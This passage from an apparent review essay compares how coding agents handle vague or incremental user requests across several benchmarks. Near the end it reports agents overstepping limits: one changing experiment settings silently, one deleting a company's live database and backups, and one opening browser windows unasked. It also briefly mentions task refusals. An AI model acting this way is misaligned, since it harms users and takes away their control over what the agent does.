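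For many requests, a quick first draft may serve the user better than a question. Suppose the user checks the draft, notices any misreading and has it corrected, with a loss of *d* for the correction. The expected loss is then (1 − *p*)*d*, and the draft is better than a question if this is less than *c*. If the model's confidence is 80% and *d* is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.04, compared with 0.1 for a question. A fix for the crash on empty input could easily work like this, because it changes a few lines and a user who sees the empty table can ask for a warning as well. Seeing a draft can also help people who don't yet know what they want. Many of the developers in SWE-chat already work this way.

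The calculation changes if the user might not notice the mistake. If half of all misreadings go unnoticed, and each of those carries the full loss of 1 + *L*, the expected loss in the same example is 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.22, and asking is the better choice again. An empty table could go unnoticed for months if the file loads without an error. *CONTRA* argues that even a mistake the user notices gets harder to correct as later code comes to depend on it.

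Some mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and agents sometimes take harmful actions without asking. If a wrong result loses 9 points instead of 1, even a model that is 97% sure should ask, because the expected loss from guessing, 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, is well above the 0.1 lost by asking. A sensible agent would therefore draft freely where changes are easy to reverse and ask before the few steps that are hard to reverse. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as behaving roughly this way in Codex.

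Agents can also ask their questions together before starting work, so that they interrupt the user once instead of several times. Claude Code and Codex have planning modes in which the agent and the developer write a specification before the agent changes any code. *SpecBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find faults in a specification, but its first version doesn't yet test whether they can repair them. This planning is likely to work best if the agent explores the project first, since Claude Opus 4.6 found few gaps on HiL-Bench from the text of the questions alone.

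## Whether stronger models lose less when detail is removed

For many requests, the user types a line or two and the agent does the work without asking a question. If the growing-lead version of the claim is right, a stronger model's lead over a weaker one should widen as these single requests get vaguer.

### Seven models on the same tasks

Kim and colleagues tested this prediction on their 381 task families, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests. The agents worked from the original benchmark text in one condition and from a realistic request in the other. The realistic requests gave either the problem alone or the problem with minor context, in the same proportions as real users' requests, and GPT-5.4 reworded them in a casual style. All seven models used mini-SWE-agent, a simple framework that lets a model run shell commands for up to 100 steps, and none could ask the user questions.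 The scores below are averages over three runs, and a few differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Original text | Realistic request | Points lost | Retention | Lead over MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 | 85% | 19.8 → 15.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 | 87% | 16.0 → 13.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 | 84% | 15.6 → 11.5 |
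| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 | 90% | 15.0 → 13.9 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 | 84% | 14.3 → 10.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 | 87% | 8.0 → 6.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 | 88% | – |

Every model did worse on the realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still the best and MiniMax M3 still the worst, so the strongest model remained the one to choose for vague requests. But contrary to what the growing-lead version predicts, the other six models' leads over MiniMax M3 all shrank, and the better model's lead shrank or reversed in 16 of the 21 possible pairs.

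The results partly support the hidden-gap version. Scores for Qwen3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the two MiMo models spanned 1.7 points on the original text and 3.3 points on the realistic requests. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task. Someone choosing between these two from the benchmark alone would have paid more for a model that was no better on realistic requests.

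The evidence for this change in ranking is thin, however. Kim and colleagues report that MiMo V2.5 Pro gained 3.7 points on Qwen3.7 Plus (p = 0.04) when a task counted as solved if at least two of the three runs solved it. On the average scores in the table, the gain is only 1.5 points. With 21 pairs to choose from, one result this strong could easily be chance. The results are compatible with hidden gaps of a few points, which would matter to a buyer choosing between close competitors but couldn't explain a large advantage.

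How much a model loses when detail is removed also depends on the kind of task. On average, the models lost 9.1 points on bug fixes but only 3.7 on feature requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 80% of its successes on bug fixes and 99% on feature requests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 82% and 89%. So which of the two looks better at coping with missing detail depends on the tasks a tester chooses.

The agents did a little more work when they had less information. Six of the seven models cost more on the realistic requests, by 6.2% on average, and took 1.8% more steps. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost slightly less and took slightly fewer steps. A model that recognised how much was missing might have explored the project far more.

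### Points, retention and log-odds

Comparing losses in points can be unfair to the stronger model, which has more successes to lose. Retention corrects for this in one way. Log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, correct for it in another:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each scale suits a different assumption about how vagueness affects performance. If vagueness causes the same number of extra failures per hundred tasks for every model, all models lose the same number of percentage points. If it turns the same share of each model's successes into failures, perhaps because one task in ten depends on a detail nobody could guess, all models have the same retention. If it makes every task harder by the same amount, all models' log-odds of success fall by roughly the same amount.

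The table below applies the three scales to the strongest and weakest models in the experiment. The last column shows what DeepSeek V4 Pro would have scored on the realistic requests if it had lost only as much as MiniMax M3 on that scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro's actual score was 45.9%.

| Scale | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiniMax M3 | DeepSeek's score with MiniMax's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 8.0 | 4.0 | 49.9% |
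| Retention | 85.2% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| Change in log-odds | −0.32 | −0.18 | 49.3% |

DeepSeek lost more on every scale, so the claim that the stronger model's lead grows when detail is removed does not hold for this pair. But the difference in retention is only three percentage points, which could have arisen by chance. Scores on the realistic requests varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points for DeepSeek and 1.7 for MiniMax. It is safer to conclude that both models lost about the same share of their successes.

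For other pairs, which model loses less depends on the scale. MiMo V2.5 Pro lost more points than MiniMax M3 (5.1 vs. 4.0) and slightly more in log-odds (0.21 vs. 0.18), but its retention was higher (90% vs. 88%).

The choice of scale matters even more when models score close to 100% on full prompts, as frontier models often do on older benchmarks. Suppose model A solves 97% of fully specified tasks and model B solves 92%, and vagueness cuts both models' odds of success to a quarter of what they were. A then solves 89% and B solves 74%, so A's lead grows from 5 points to 15. A's retention is also higher, at 92% against 81%. Yet A is no better than B at filling gaps, since vagueness cut both models' odds by the same factor. The full prompts were too easy to show how much stronger A already was. A growing lead on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the stronger model understands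 people better, unless the lead also grows in log-odds. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, success rates were between 30% and 54%, so this effect can't have mattered much.

### Which details mattered

To find out which missing information caused the losses, Kim and colleagues tested the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models while removing one kind of information at a time from the requests. For bug fixes, they started with all five kinds, then removed the minor context, the software environment, the steps to reproduce the bug and the desired behaviour, in that order, until only the problem was left.

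Removing the first three lowered success by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour then lowered it by another 8.0 points on average, and this drop was statistically significant for all four models.

| Model | Problem and desired behaviour | Problem only | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.6% | 48.1% | 8.5 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.8% | 45.3% | 7.5 | 86% |
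| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 46.5% | 8.9 | 84% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 52.8% | 45.7% | 7.1 | 87% |

This is a cleaner test of the growing-lead version than the main experiment, because the two prompts differ in only one kind of information, the kind an agent most needs to infer. In both families, the Pro model lost slightly more than the weaker model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over Flash shrank from 3.8 points to 2.8, and MiMo V2.5 Pro's lead over MiMo V2.5 shrank from 2.6 to 0.8. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't suggest that the stronger models were better at inferring the correct behavior from a description of the bug.

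The result doesn't depend much on the order in which Kim and colleagues removed the information. When they added the desired behaviour to five different combinations of the other kinds of information, the two DeepSeek models' success rose by 6.4 to 10.4 points every time. Some of that benefit may come from details that only the tests need, since the researchers' text for SWE-Bench Pro includes the requirements that the benchmark's makers wrote.

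For feature requests, the most useful addition was the motivation, or why the user wants the feature. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but most of this drop came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points. The other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that motivation matters less than desired behaviour because a feature request already describes what the software should do.

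Casual wording made no clear difference. When only the style changed and all the information stayed, success on bug fixes didn't change on average, and success on feature requests fell by 1.8 points. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. A user whose program crashes on empty input can therefore report it in casual language. Adding "it should return an empty table" would probably help more than adding the software version or even the steps to reproduce the crash.

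### How far these results extend

Kim and colleagues could use only tasks for which every kind of information was available, so their full prompts were unusually detailed even for a benchmark. Models would probably lose less if they started from a typical benchmark description. But even with the realistic requests, the agents received any interface details SWE-Bench Pro supplied, such as the names and inputs of functions, which a real user wouldn't give. The selected tasks were also harder than the ones left out. Given the original text, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the selected tasks and 63.0% of the others.

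The earlier *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) also used patterns from real interactions to rewrite existing repository tasks as the kind of messages developers send to agents. Kim and colleagues point out that these rewrites changed several properties of each description at once. A fall in success could therefore come from missing information, the new style or both. Missing information is the more likely cause, because style mattered little in Kim and colleagues' own experiment.

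The main limitation is that the study did not test the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which could have a skill that the seven tested models lack. Still, the results show that models that are better at coding don't necessarily cope better with missing detail.

### A test with stronger models

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including stronger ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks such as scheduling meetings, analysing logs and repairing software. Each task has a full version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. To succeed, an agent has to finish the task and obey all the constraints in the full version. Each model attempted every version three times in each of four frameworks, for a total of 20,160 runs.

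In the table below, the first two score columns are averages over all runs. The last two show the share of underspecified cases that a model solved in at least one of its three runs and in all three, respectively.

| Model | Full prompt | Underspecified | Retention | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 20% | 23.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 16% | 21.0% | 7.1% |
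| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 30% | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 34% | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 30% | 32.4% | 8.5% |

The two models that led with full prompts came fourth and fifth with underspecified ones. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 15 points ahead of GLM-5.3 to almost 7 points behind, and from nearly tied with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 8 points behind, a large gap that did not appear with full prompts. Taken at face value, these results are much worse for the growing-lead version than Kim and colleagues' results are.

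But many of the underspecified tasks are unlike anything a user would reasonably expect an agent to complete. In one, the full prompt asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives the file's location and some restrictions without asking for anything. In both cases, an agent succeeds only if it submits the line count. A model that wrote an excellent summary in words would fail. When the constraints were missing, every model scored zero, because the agents had to obey rules that nobody had told them. In the scheduling task, the prompt even encouraged them to use any validation material that seemed useful, and the scoring then counted this as a violation. (Leaving these cases out doesn't change the order of the models.)

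The agents also got no reply when they asked a question, so a model that sensibly stopped to ask would score as a failure. To see how much this mattered, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same model's average result on the full prompt. The order of the models stayed the same, so unanswered questions don't explain why the GPT models fell behind. The limit of 300 seconds per run doesn't explain it either, since under the underspecified prompts DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 1.2%.

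Part of DeepSeek V4 Flash's advantage over Sol comes from being less consistent. Flash solved far more cases than Sol in at least one attempt, but only slightly more in all attempts. When a prompt has several plausible readings, a model that varies its guess will sometimes choose the right one, while a model that always chooses the same reading will be either always right or always wrong. A user who sends a request once would still do better with Flash on these tasks, but that advantage is weak evidence that Flash is better at inferring what people mean.

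The framework had a surprisingly large effect on scores when prompts were underspecified. With full prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 82.6% and 84.7% in all four frameworks. With underspecified prompts, it scored 24.3% in OpenClaw, less than a percentage point behind DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only 6.9% in NanoBot. GLM-5.3 scored 30.6% in NanoBot, the highest underspecified score of any combination of model and framework. This suggests that Sol's strength on full prompts didn't prevent a large drop when information was missing, and that the size of the drop depended heavily on the framework.

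### Professional work and data analysis

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, reports a similar experiment outside coding. The benchmark's tasks span 44 occupations and take experienced professionals several hours on average. Experts in the relevant occupation compare a model's finished work, such as a document or spreadsheet, with a human professional's, without being told which is which. The standard prompts are detailed, and the graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified.

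Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out information such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and had particular trouble working out the missing context. This is good evidence that missing detail matters in professional work too, but they tested only GPT-5 this way, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would have lost less.

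Another of their experiments suggests that some of the requirements a model fails to infer depend little on the individual user. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had black squares in place of some characters, which no client would want. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its documents for errors, view them as images and avoid unusual characters. The black squares disappeared, and the share of comparisons in which experts preferred GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points. A developer could build such instructions into a product, and its users might then believe that the model had become better at guessing what they wanted.

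*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data-analysis software company TextQL, includes some of the most recent models. It simulates a food delivery company in New York and gives agents access to the company's records. Some of the 210 tasks come in two versions, with and without hints. In one task, the agent has to cut $9.6 million from the bonuses the company pays its couriers. The prompt without hints leaves out what the bonuses do in the simulation, which is save the company from paying higher rates when couriers are scarce.

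Claude Opus 5.5 worked this out from the records and cut the bonuses that saved the least, scoring 99 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra tried to preserve as many hours of courier work as possible. Its plan met the budget but lost money overall, and it scored 0. When the prompt explained what the bonuses were for and mentioned that the company had withheld some of them at random, Astra scored 74.9. It had already found the random test without help, so it probably failed the first time because it didn't know the bonuses' purpose. With the hints, Opus could have led Astra by at most about 25 points, compared with 99 without them. Opus also has the higher average on the whole benchmark, 59.5 to 51.8, so this result fits the idea that stronger models lose less when detail is removed.

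This is only one task, however, with one run per prompt at each level of reasoning effort. On another task, finding fraudulent restaurants, Astra scored around 90 at low and high effort but failed to separate the fraudulent restaurants from the innocent ones at medium and extra-high effort. When results vary this erratically, luck could explain much of a 99-point gap between two single runs.

Other tasks left out details that no model could infer. In one, models had to report how many orders the company had turned away because kitchens were full. All 47 combinations of model and effort level gave the wrong answer, and 27 gave the same wrong number for January. At one effort level, Claude Opus 5.5 found the right field in the records but deliberately rejected it. After Tomitsuka and colleagues specified that the question was about refusals by the delivery platform rather than by the restaurants,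 18 of the 47 passed. Before that, stronger models had no advantage over weaker ones, because nothing in the task indicated which meaning the company intended.

More detail could also lower scores. In a task about couriers who steal orders, the longer prompt described the scheme and recommended looking at how the company had treated past suspects. But the company had missed many of the thieves, so its past decisions were a poor guide. At high effort, Astra trained its fraud detector on those decisions and caught none of the 78 thieves. With the shorter prompt, it checked where couriers had been and caught 40 of the thieves without banning anyone innocent. The average score across all models and effort levels rose from 8.8 to 32.0 without the extra detail.

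## What happens when requirements arrive during a conversation

Users often add requirements after a vague first request. After the agent fixes the crash on empty input, for example, the user might ask for a warning in the log, and then add that a missing file should still raise an error. Users make many such corrections after seeing the agent's work because agents rarely ask first. King and Flanigan (2026) point out in *Dialogue-SWEBench* that agents in the SWE-chat sessions sought clarification only 1–2% of the time.

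A model that guesses the user's requirements well at the start should need fewer corrections. As more requirements arrive, though, it has to keep track of all the earlier ones and change its own code without breaking what already works. In the example, adding the error for missing files mustn't remove the warning for empty ones. A low score in a conversation can therefore come from losing track of requirements or revising code badly, as well as from misreading the user.

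### Splitting complete prompts into pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and school maths problems. The researchers took about 100 complete prompts for each kind and split them into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, and the conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. In one maths problem, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

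When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every kind of task. The scoring favoured the conversations, because the model could answer several times and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt.

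Strong models also lost performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its performance on average and GPT-4.1 kept 61.8%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. Two other weak models, OLMo 2 and Claude 3 Haiku, kept only about half. On the Python tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Llama 3.3 70B shrank from 25.4 points to 16.5.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Each model attempted each task ten times, and its good attempts (the 90th percentile) were only 16% worse in conversation, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to offer a full solution too early, guess the missing details and keep building on those guesses after the user had supplied the real ones. Warning them that the user would probably reveal information over several turns improved performance by only 1%. Repeating all the earlier requirements at every turn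 raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%, compared with 93.0% when it received complete prompts.

Newer models do only a little better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33%, although some lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used four of the original tasks and revealed the pieces in a more logical order. GPT-5.2 still fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, while the older, weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 86.9% to 53.6%. GPT-5.2 therefore went from almost 6 points ahead to about 5 points behind.

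Liu and colleagues argue that models fail because they assume what an average user would want, and that larger models can't solve this because the information they need is absent from the conversation. That explanation doesn't fit the test very well, since the user has revealed every piece of information by the end. Their experiments suggest that models have trouble combining what they have been told. When a second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%. The memory tool Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only 3 points. The models' own replies also seem to lower their performance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting the model's earlier answers from the conversation partly restored performance on the split maths problems.

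Developers can directly train models to handle requirements that arrive during a conversation. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a prompt split across several turns as they would to the complete prompt. The models then performed 92–100% as well on split prompts as on complete ones.

### The same tests with a demanding user

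Most of these tasks need only a short answer. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 75 large software tasks, chosen from three existing benchmarks for their complex, many-layered instructions. In one condition, the agent received the full instructions. In the other, it had to learn them from a simulated user, and its final code still had to pass the original checks.

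The simulated user imitates the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat. It opens with a short request and approves almost any reasonable plan. If the agent asks about details at this stage, the user often tells it to decide. Once there is code, the user reads it and raises one problem at a time, such as a function with the wrong name. Early clarifying questions therefore help the agent less here than in HiL-Bench.

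Each model attempted every task once with full instructions and twice in conversation. The leads and retention below follow from the published success rates.

| Model | Full instructions | Conversation | 95% interval, conversation | Retention | Lead over Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 20.2–34.3% | 53% | 29.4 → 7.9 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 18.5–32.1% | 51% | 26.7 → 5.9 |
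| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 12.1–24.2% | 59% | 8.0 → −1.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 9.9–21.2% | 58% | 4.0 → −4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 13.2–25.7% | 88% | – |

Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 were still the best models, but their leads over Sonnet 4.6 shrank by more than 20 points. They also lost more than the other three models in both retention and log-odds. This is the opposite of what the growing-lead version predicts, and the leads narrowed much more than Kim and colleagues found with single requests.

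Sonnet's 88% is probably too high. Its score with full instructions comes from a single run of 75 tasks, and a 95% interval for it would run from about 14% to 32%. In another experiment, where the user was more forthcoming, Sonnet solved 25.3% of the tasks in conversation, more than it solved with full instructions, so the full-instruction run may have scored low by chance.

Without Sonnet, the pattern looks more like the equal-retention case. The other four models kept between 51% and 59% of their successes, differences that could easily be due to chance, and Opus 4.8's lead over Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.4 points to 12.0. The intervals for all five models overlap in conversation, and they are somewhat too narrow because two attempts at the same task are counted as independent.

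### Better starts and smaller leads

The stronger models seemed to understand the tasks better from the start. To measure this, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 turn each task's full instructions into a 100-point checklist. Sonnet 4.6 then used it to score the agent's first plan and each later version of its code. The best models' plans covered more than 80% of the goals, even though the user had given only a brief description.

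In one task, the user wants Open Library, an online book catalogue, to stop creating duplicate author records when it imports data. GPT 5.5's plan scored 96 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. GPT 5.5 had read the code closely enough to notice that the import saved only new authors, so any change to an existing author would be lost. A user would want an agent to find unstated requirements like this one.

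But much of the gap came from requirements that needed no inference. The opening request already asked for new identifiers to be merged into existing records and for an error when identifiers conflict, and Gemini's plan covered neither. GPT 5.5 had also written the checklist, which may have favoured its own way of dividing up the task.

Knowing the goals was not enough to solve most tasks. By the end of the conversation, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had each addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, but none solved more than 27% of the tasks. To find the causes, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 audit 287 failed runs, each of which could receive several labels.

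| Cause of failure | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical bug | About a third | A counter of bytes sent stays at zero |
| Forgotten requirement | About a third | A new feature omits notifications the user had asked for earlier |
| Misreading or bad assumption | About 14% | The code treats a group of errors as a single error |
| Requirement never revealed | About 12% | The tests rely on a default list of allowed websites that the user never mentioned |
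| Later change breaks earlier work | The remainder | A rule for merging lists stops working after further revisions |

Better inference would most directly prevent misreadings and bad assumptions, which make up only about a seventh of the labels. Forgotten requirements are more than twice as common. We can't tell from the audit how much of the fall in scores each cause explains, because agents also write bugs when they have full instructions. The audit also doesn't give separate figures for each model. Failures caused by requirements that the user never revealed are faults in the test, and the agent could hardly have avoided them.

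A model's lead can shrink in conversation even if it is better at finding out what users want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A writes correct code for 50% of tasks when it knows all the requirements, and model B does so for 25%. In conversation, A learns all the requirements 80% of the time and B 70% of the time, and each remembers all of them 65% of the time. If these steps are independent, A solves 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.65 = 26% of the tasks and B solves 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 11%, so A's lead falls from 25 percentage points to 15.

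In this example A still has higher retention than B, whereas the strongest models in SWE-Interact did not have higher retention than weaker ones. This may be because the tasks only a strong model can solve have more requirements to lose. An agent with a 95% chance of keeping each requirement will keep all of them 81% of the time when there are four, but only 54% of the time when there are twelve. A weaker model, which mostly solves the simpler tasks, would then lose a smaller share of its successes. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

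The stronger models' better starts were still somewhat useful. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 wrote more of their code in the first version and changed less of it later, and Opus rewrote the least overall. A developer who reviews every revision would appreciate this even if the success rate were the same.

### How much the simulated user matters

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user, who introduces the requirements when the agent asks and has no instructions to hold them back. Conversations were about half as long. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user and 22.7% with the nitpicker, while GPT 5.5 solved 29.3% and 25.3%. (The same model, Opus 4.7, played both users.)

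Opus 4.8 scored about 21 points lower with the easier user than with the full instructions, and only another 7 points lower when the user was difficult. In the one neutral conversation the researchers print, the user describes the feature at length in the first message and approves the first version of the code. Much of the drop in SWE-Interact may therefore have little to do with vague opening requests. Some of it could come from details the simulated user left out or changed when passing on the instructions.

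The results also depend on which model plays the user. With Opus 4.7 as the nitpicker, GPT 5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7%. With GPT 5.5 as the nitpicker, Opus 4.8 won by 30.7% to 24.0%, and its lead over Sonnet 4.6 rose from 2.7 points to 13.1. As the nitpicker, GPT 5.5 inspected the agents' code several times as often as Opus 4.7 did and spread its requirements over more turns. Raghavendra and colleagues think its more thorough criticism helped agents end up with complete requirements. With 75 runs per score, some of these differences could be due to chance, but a lead of a few points in this kind of test shouldn't decide which model to buy.

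### When the framework prompts the agent to ask

King and Flanigan's simulated user is more cooperative. They converted all 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified into conversations that open with a paraphrase of the bug report's title, without the critical details. The user has the rest of the report but can't see the code, and answers the agent's messages. They tested each model in three versions of the OpenHands framework: the standard one, one that instructs the agent to interact with the user, and one in which the agent lists the details it needs and marks them as unknown until it learns them.

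| Model | Ordinary | Told to interact | Lists missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

GPT-5 led GPT-5 mini by 13.2 points in the ordinary framework, but this lead disappeared in the other two. In the ordinary framework, GPT-5's conversations averaged 12.2 turns and GPT-5 mini's averaged 2.1. Much of GPT-5's advantage seems to have come from talking to the user more, which a few instructions could apparently get GPT-5 mini to do as well.

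King and Flanigan conclude that models that are better at coding aren't always better at dialogue. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on the harder engineering problems but worse on the simpler ones, in some cases because it asked needless questions or failed to follow up on a missing detail. Every run used a conversation, however, so we can't tell how large GPT-5's lead would have been with full descriptions in the same frameworks, or whether the conversations reduced it.

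### Results for newer models

The most recent comparison includes several models that were at or near the frontier in autumn 2026. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 72 bug-fixing tasks and ran the tests after every turn. Fifty tasks have one bug and a limit of five turns. The other 22 introduce a second bug and allow eight turns. The simulated user follows patterns from 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. It may describe a problem clearly in one message and vaguely in the next, and it sometimes suggests the wrong cause.

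The table shows the four best models. The first column of scores comes from a separate set of 42 ordinary benchmark tasks, so only the other columns are directly comparable.

| Model | Ordinary benchmark | Solved in 1 turn | Within 2 | Within 4 | Within 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
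| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |

Fable 5.1 scored highest both on the ordinary benchmark and after one message from the user. Once the user could reply, Opus 5 overtook it, and by the eighth turn Astra had gone from 19 points behind Fable to more than 5 points ahead. These results favor Fable for someone who sends only one message and Opus 5 for someone who expects to make a correction or two. The final ranking is uncertain because only 5 of the 55 pairs of models differed significantly in how many tasks they eventually solved. Wu and colleagues also counted the tasks Fable refused as failures.

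A success by the eighth turn can mean much more work for the user than a success by the second. *SWE-Together* (2026), which turns recorded coding sessions into tasks, measures the corrections an agent needs separately from whether its final code is right. Wu and colleagues combine speed and success in one score:

score = (*K* + 1 − *k*) / *K*

*K* is the maximum number of turns and *k* is the number the agent used, counting a turn as half if the agent didn't change the code. An agent that fixes a single bug on the second of five turns scores 0.8, and one that never fixes it scores 0. Opus 5 came first with 0.640, Fable 5.1 second with 0.593, and Astra fourth with 0.561. These differences are smaller than the margin of error on each score, which is roughly 0.08 to 0.09.

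Wu and colleagues also varied the user while keeping the tasks fixed. Four models worked on the 50 single-bug tasks, first with a user who always described the problem clearly and was right about its cause, then with the more realistic user.

| Model | Clear and correct user | Realistic user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
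| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

Opus 5's lead over Astra grew from 0.032 to 0.088, which supports the hidden-gap version. But the weakest model improved, and the better model's lead shrank in four of the six model pairs. Opus 5 may be unusually robust to unclear users, but stronger models did not generally pull ahead in these results.

Fable 5.1's results fit especially poorly with the claim that the best models lead because they handle vague requests better. Across the 72 tasks, it scored 0.268 higher when the user's opening message was clear than when it was vague, the largest difference among the eleven models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.088 higher when the opening was vague. The tasks with clear openings were different from those with vague ones, so each difference partly reflects how hard the tasks were. But task difficulty can't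 easily explain why the two models differed so much, since both faced the same tasks and opening messages.

Other evidence also suggests that no model is best for every way of working. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed recorded sessions with new agents and a simulated user who adapts to what each agent does. The top model of the five depended on how users specified their goals and developed them during the session.

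## When models misread or exceed what the user wanted

Success rates count all failures equally, but some are much worse for the user than others. An agent asked to fix a crash on empty input files might fix one loading function and leave the same fault in another. It might instead rewrite all the loading code, or delete the empty files so that the error never appears.

### Three kinds of error

A model reads a request too literally when it does what the words say but leaves out something the user expected. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users who want more than the task strictly requires to say so. In its example, the improved version of the prompt "create an analytics dashboard" asks for as many relevant features as possible.

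A model overreaches when it acts on something the user never meant as an instruction. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) describes running experiments with Claude, which responded to an offhand remark, or a question meant for later, by changing many variables in the next run without telling anyone. Breunig then had to find the changes and repeat the run.

A model overreaches when it does something the user didn't permit. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS, which runs a system that car-rental businesses rely on. The user reportedly meant the agent to work only in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups.

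A model can overreach even when it understands the goal. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to look through a project's dependencies and help find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. The model opened Firefox and Safari windows on Willison's computer, although Willison had not told it to control a browser. Willison watched "in fascination", but someone with private pages open might have been alarmed. Overreach depends on what the user would have allowed, which users rarely state in short requests.

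### Why reducing one error can increase another

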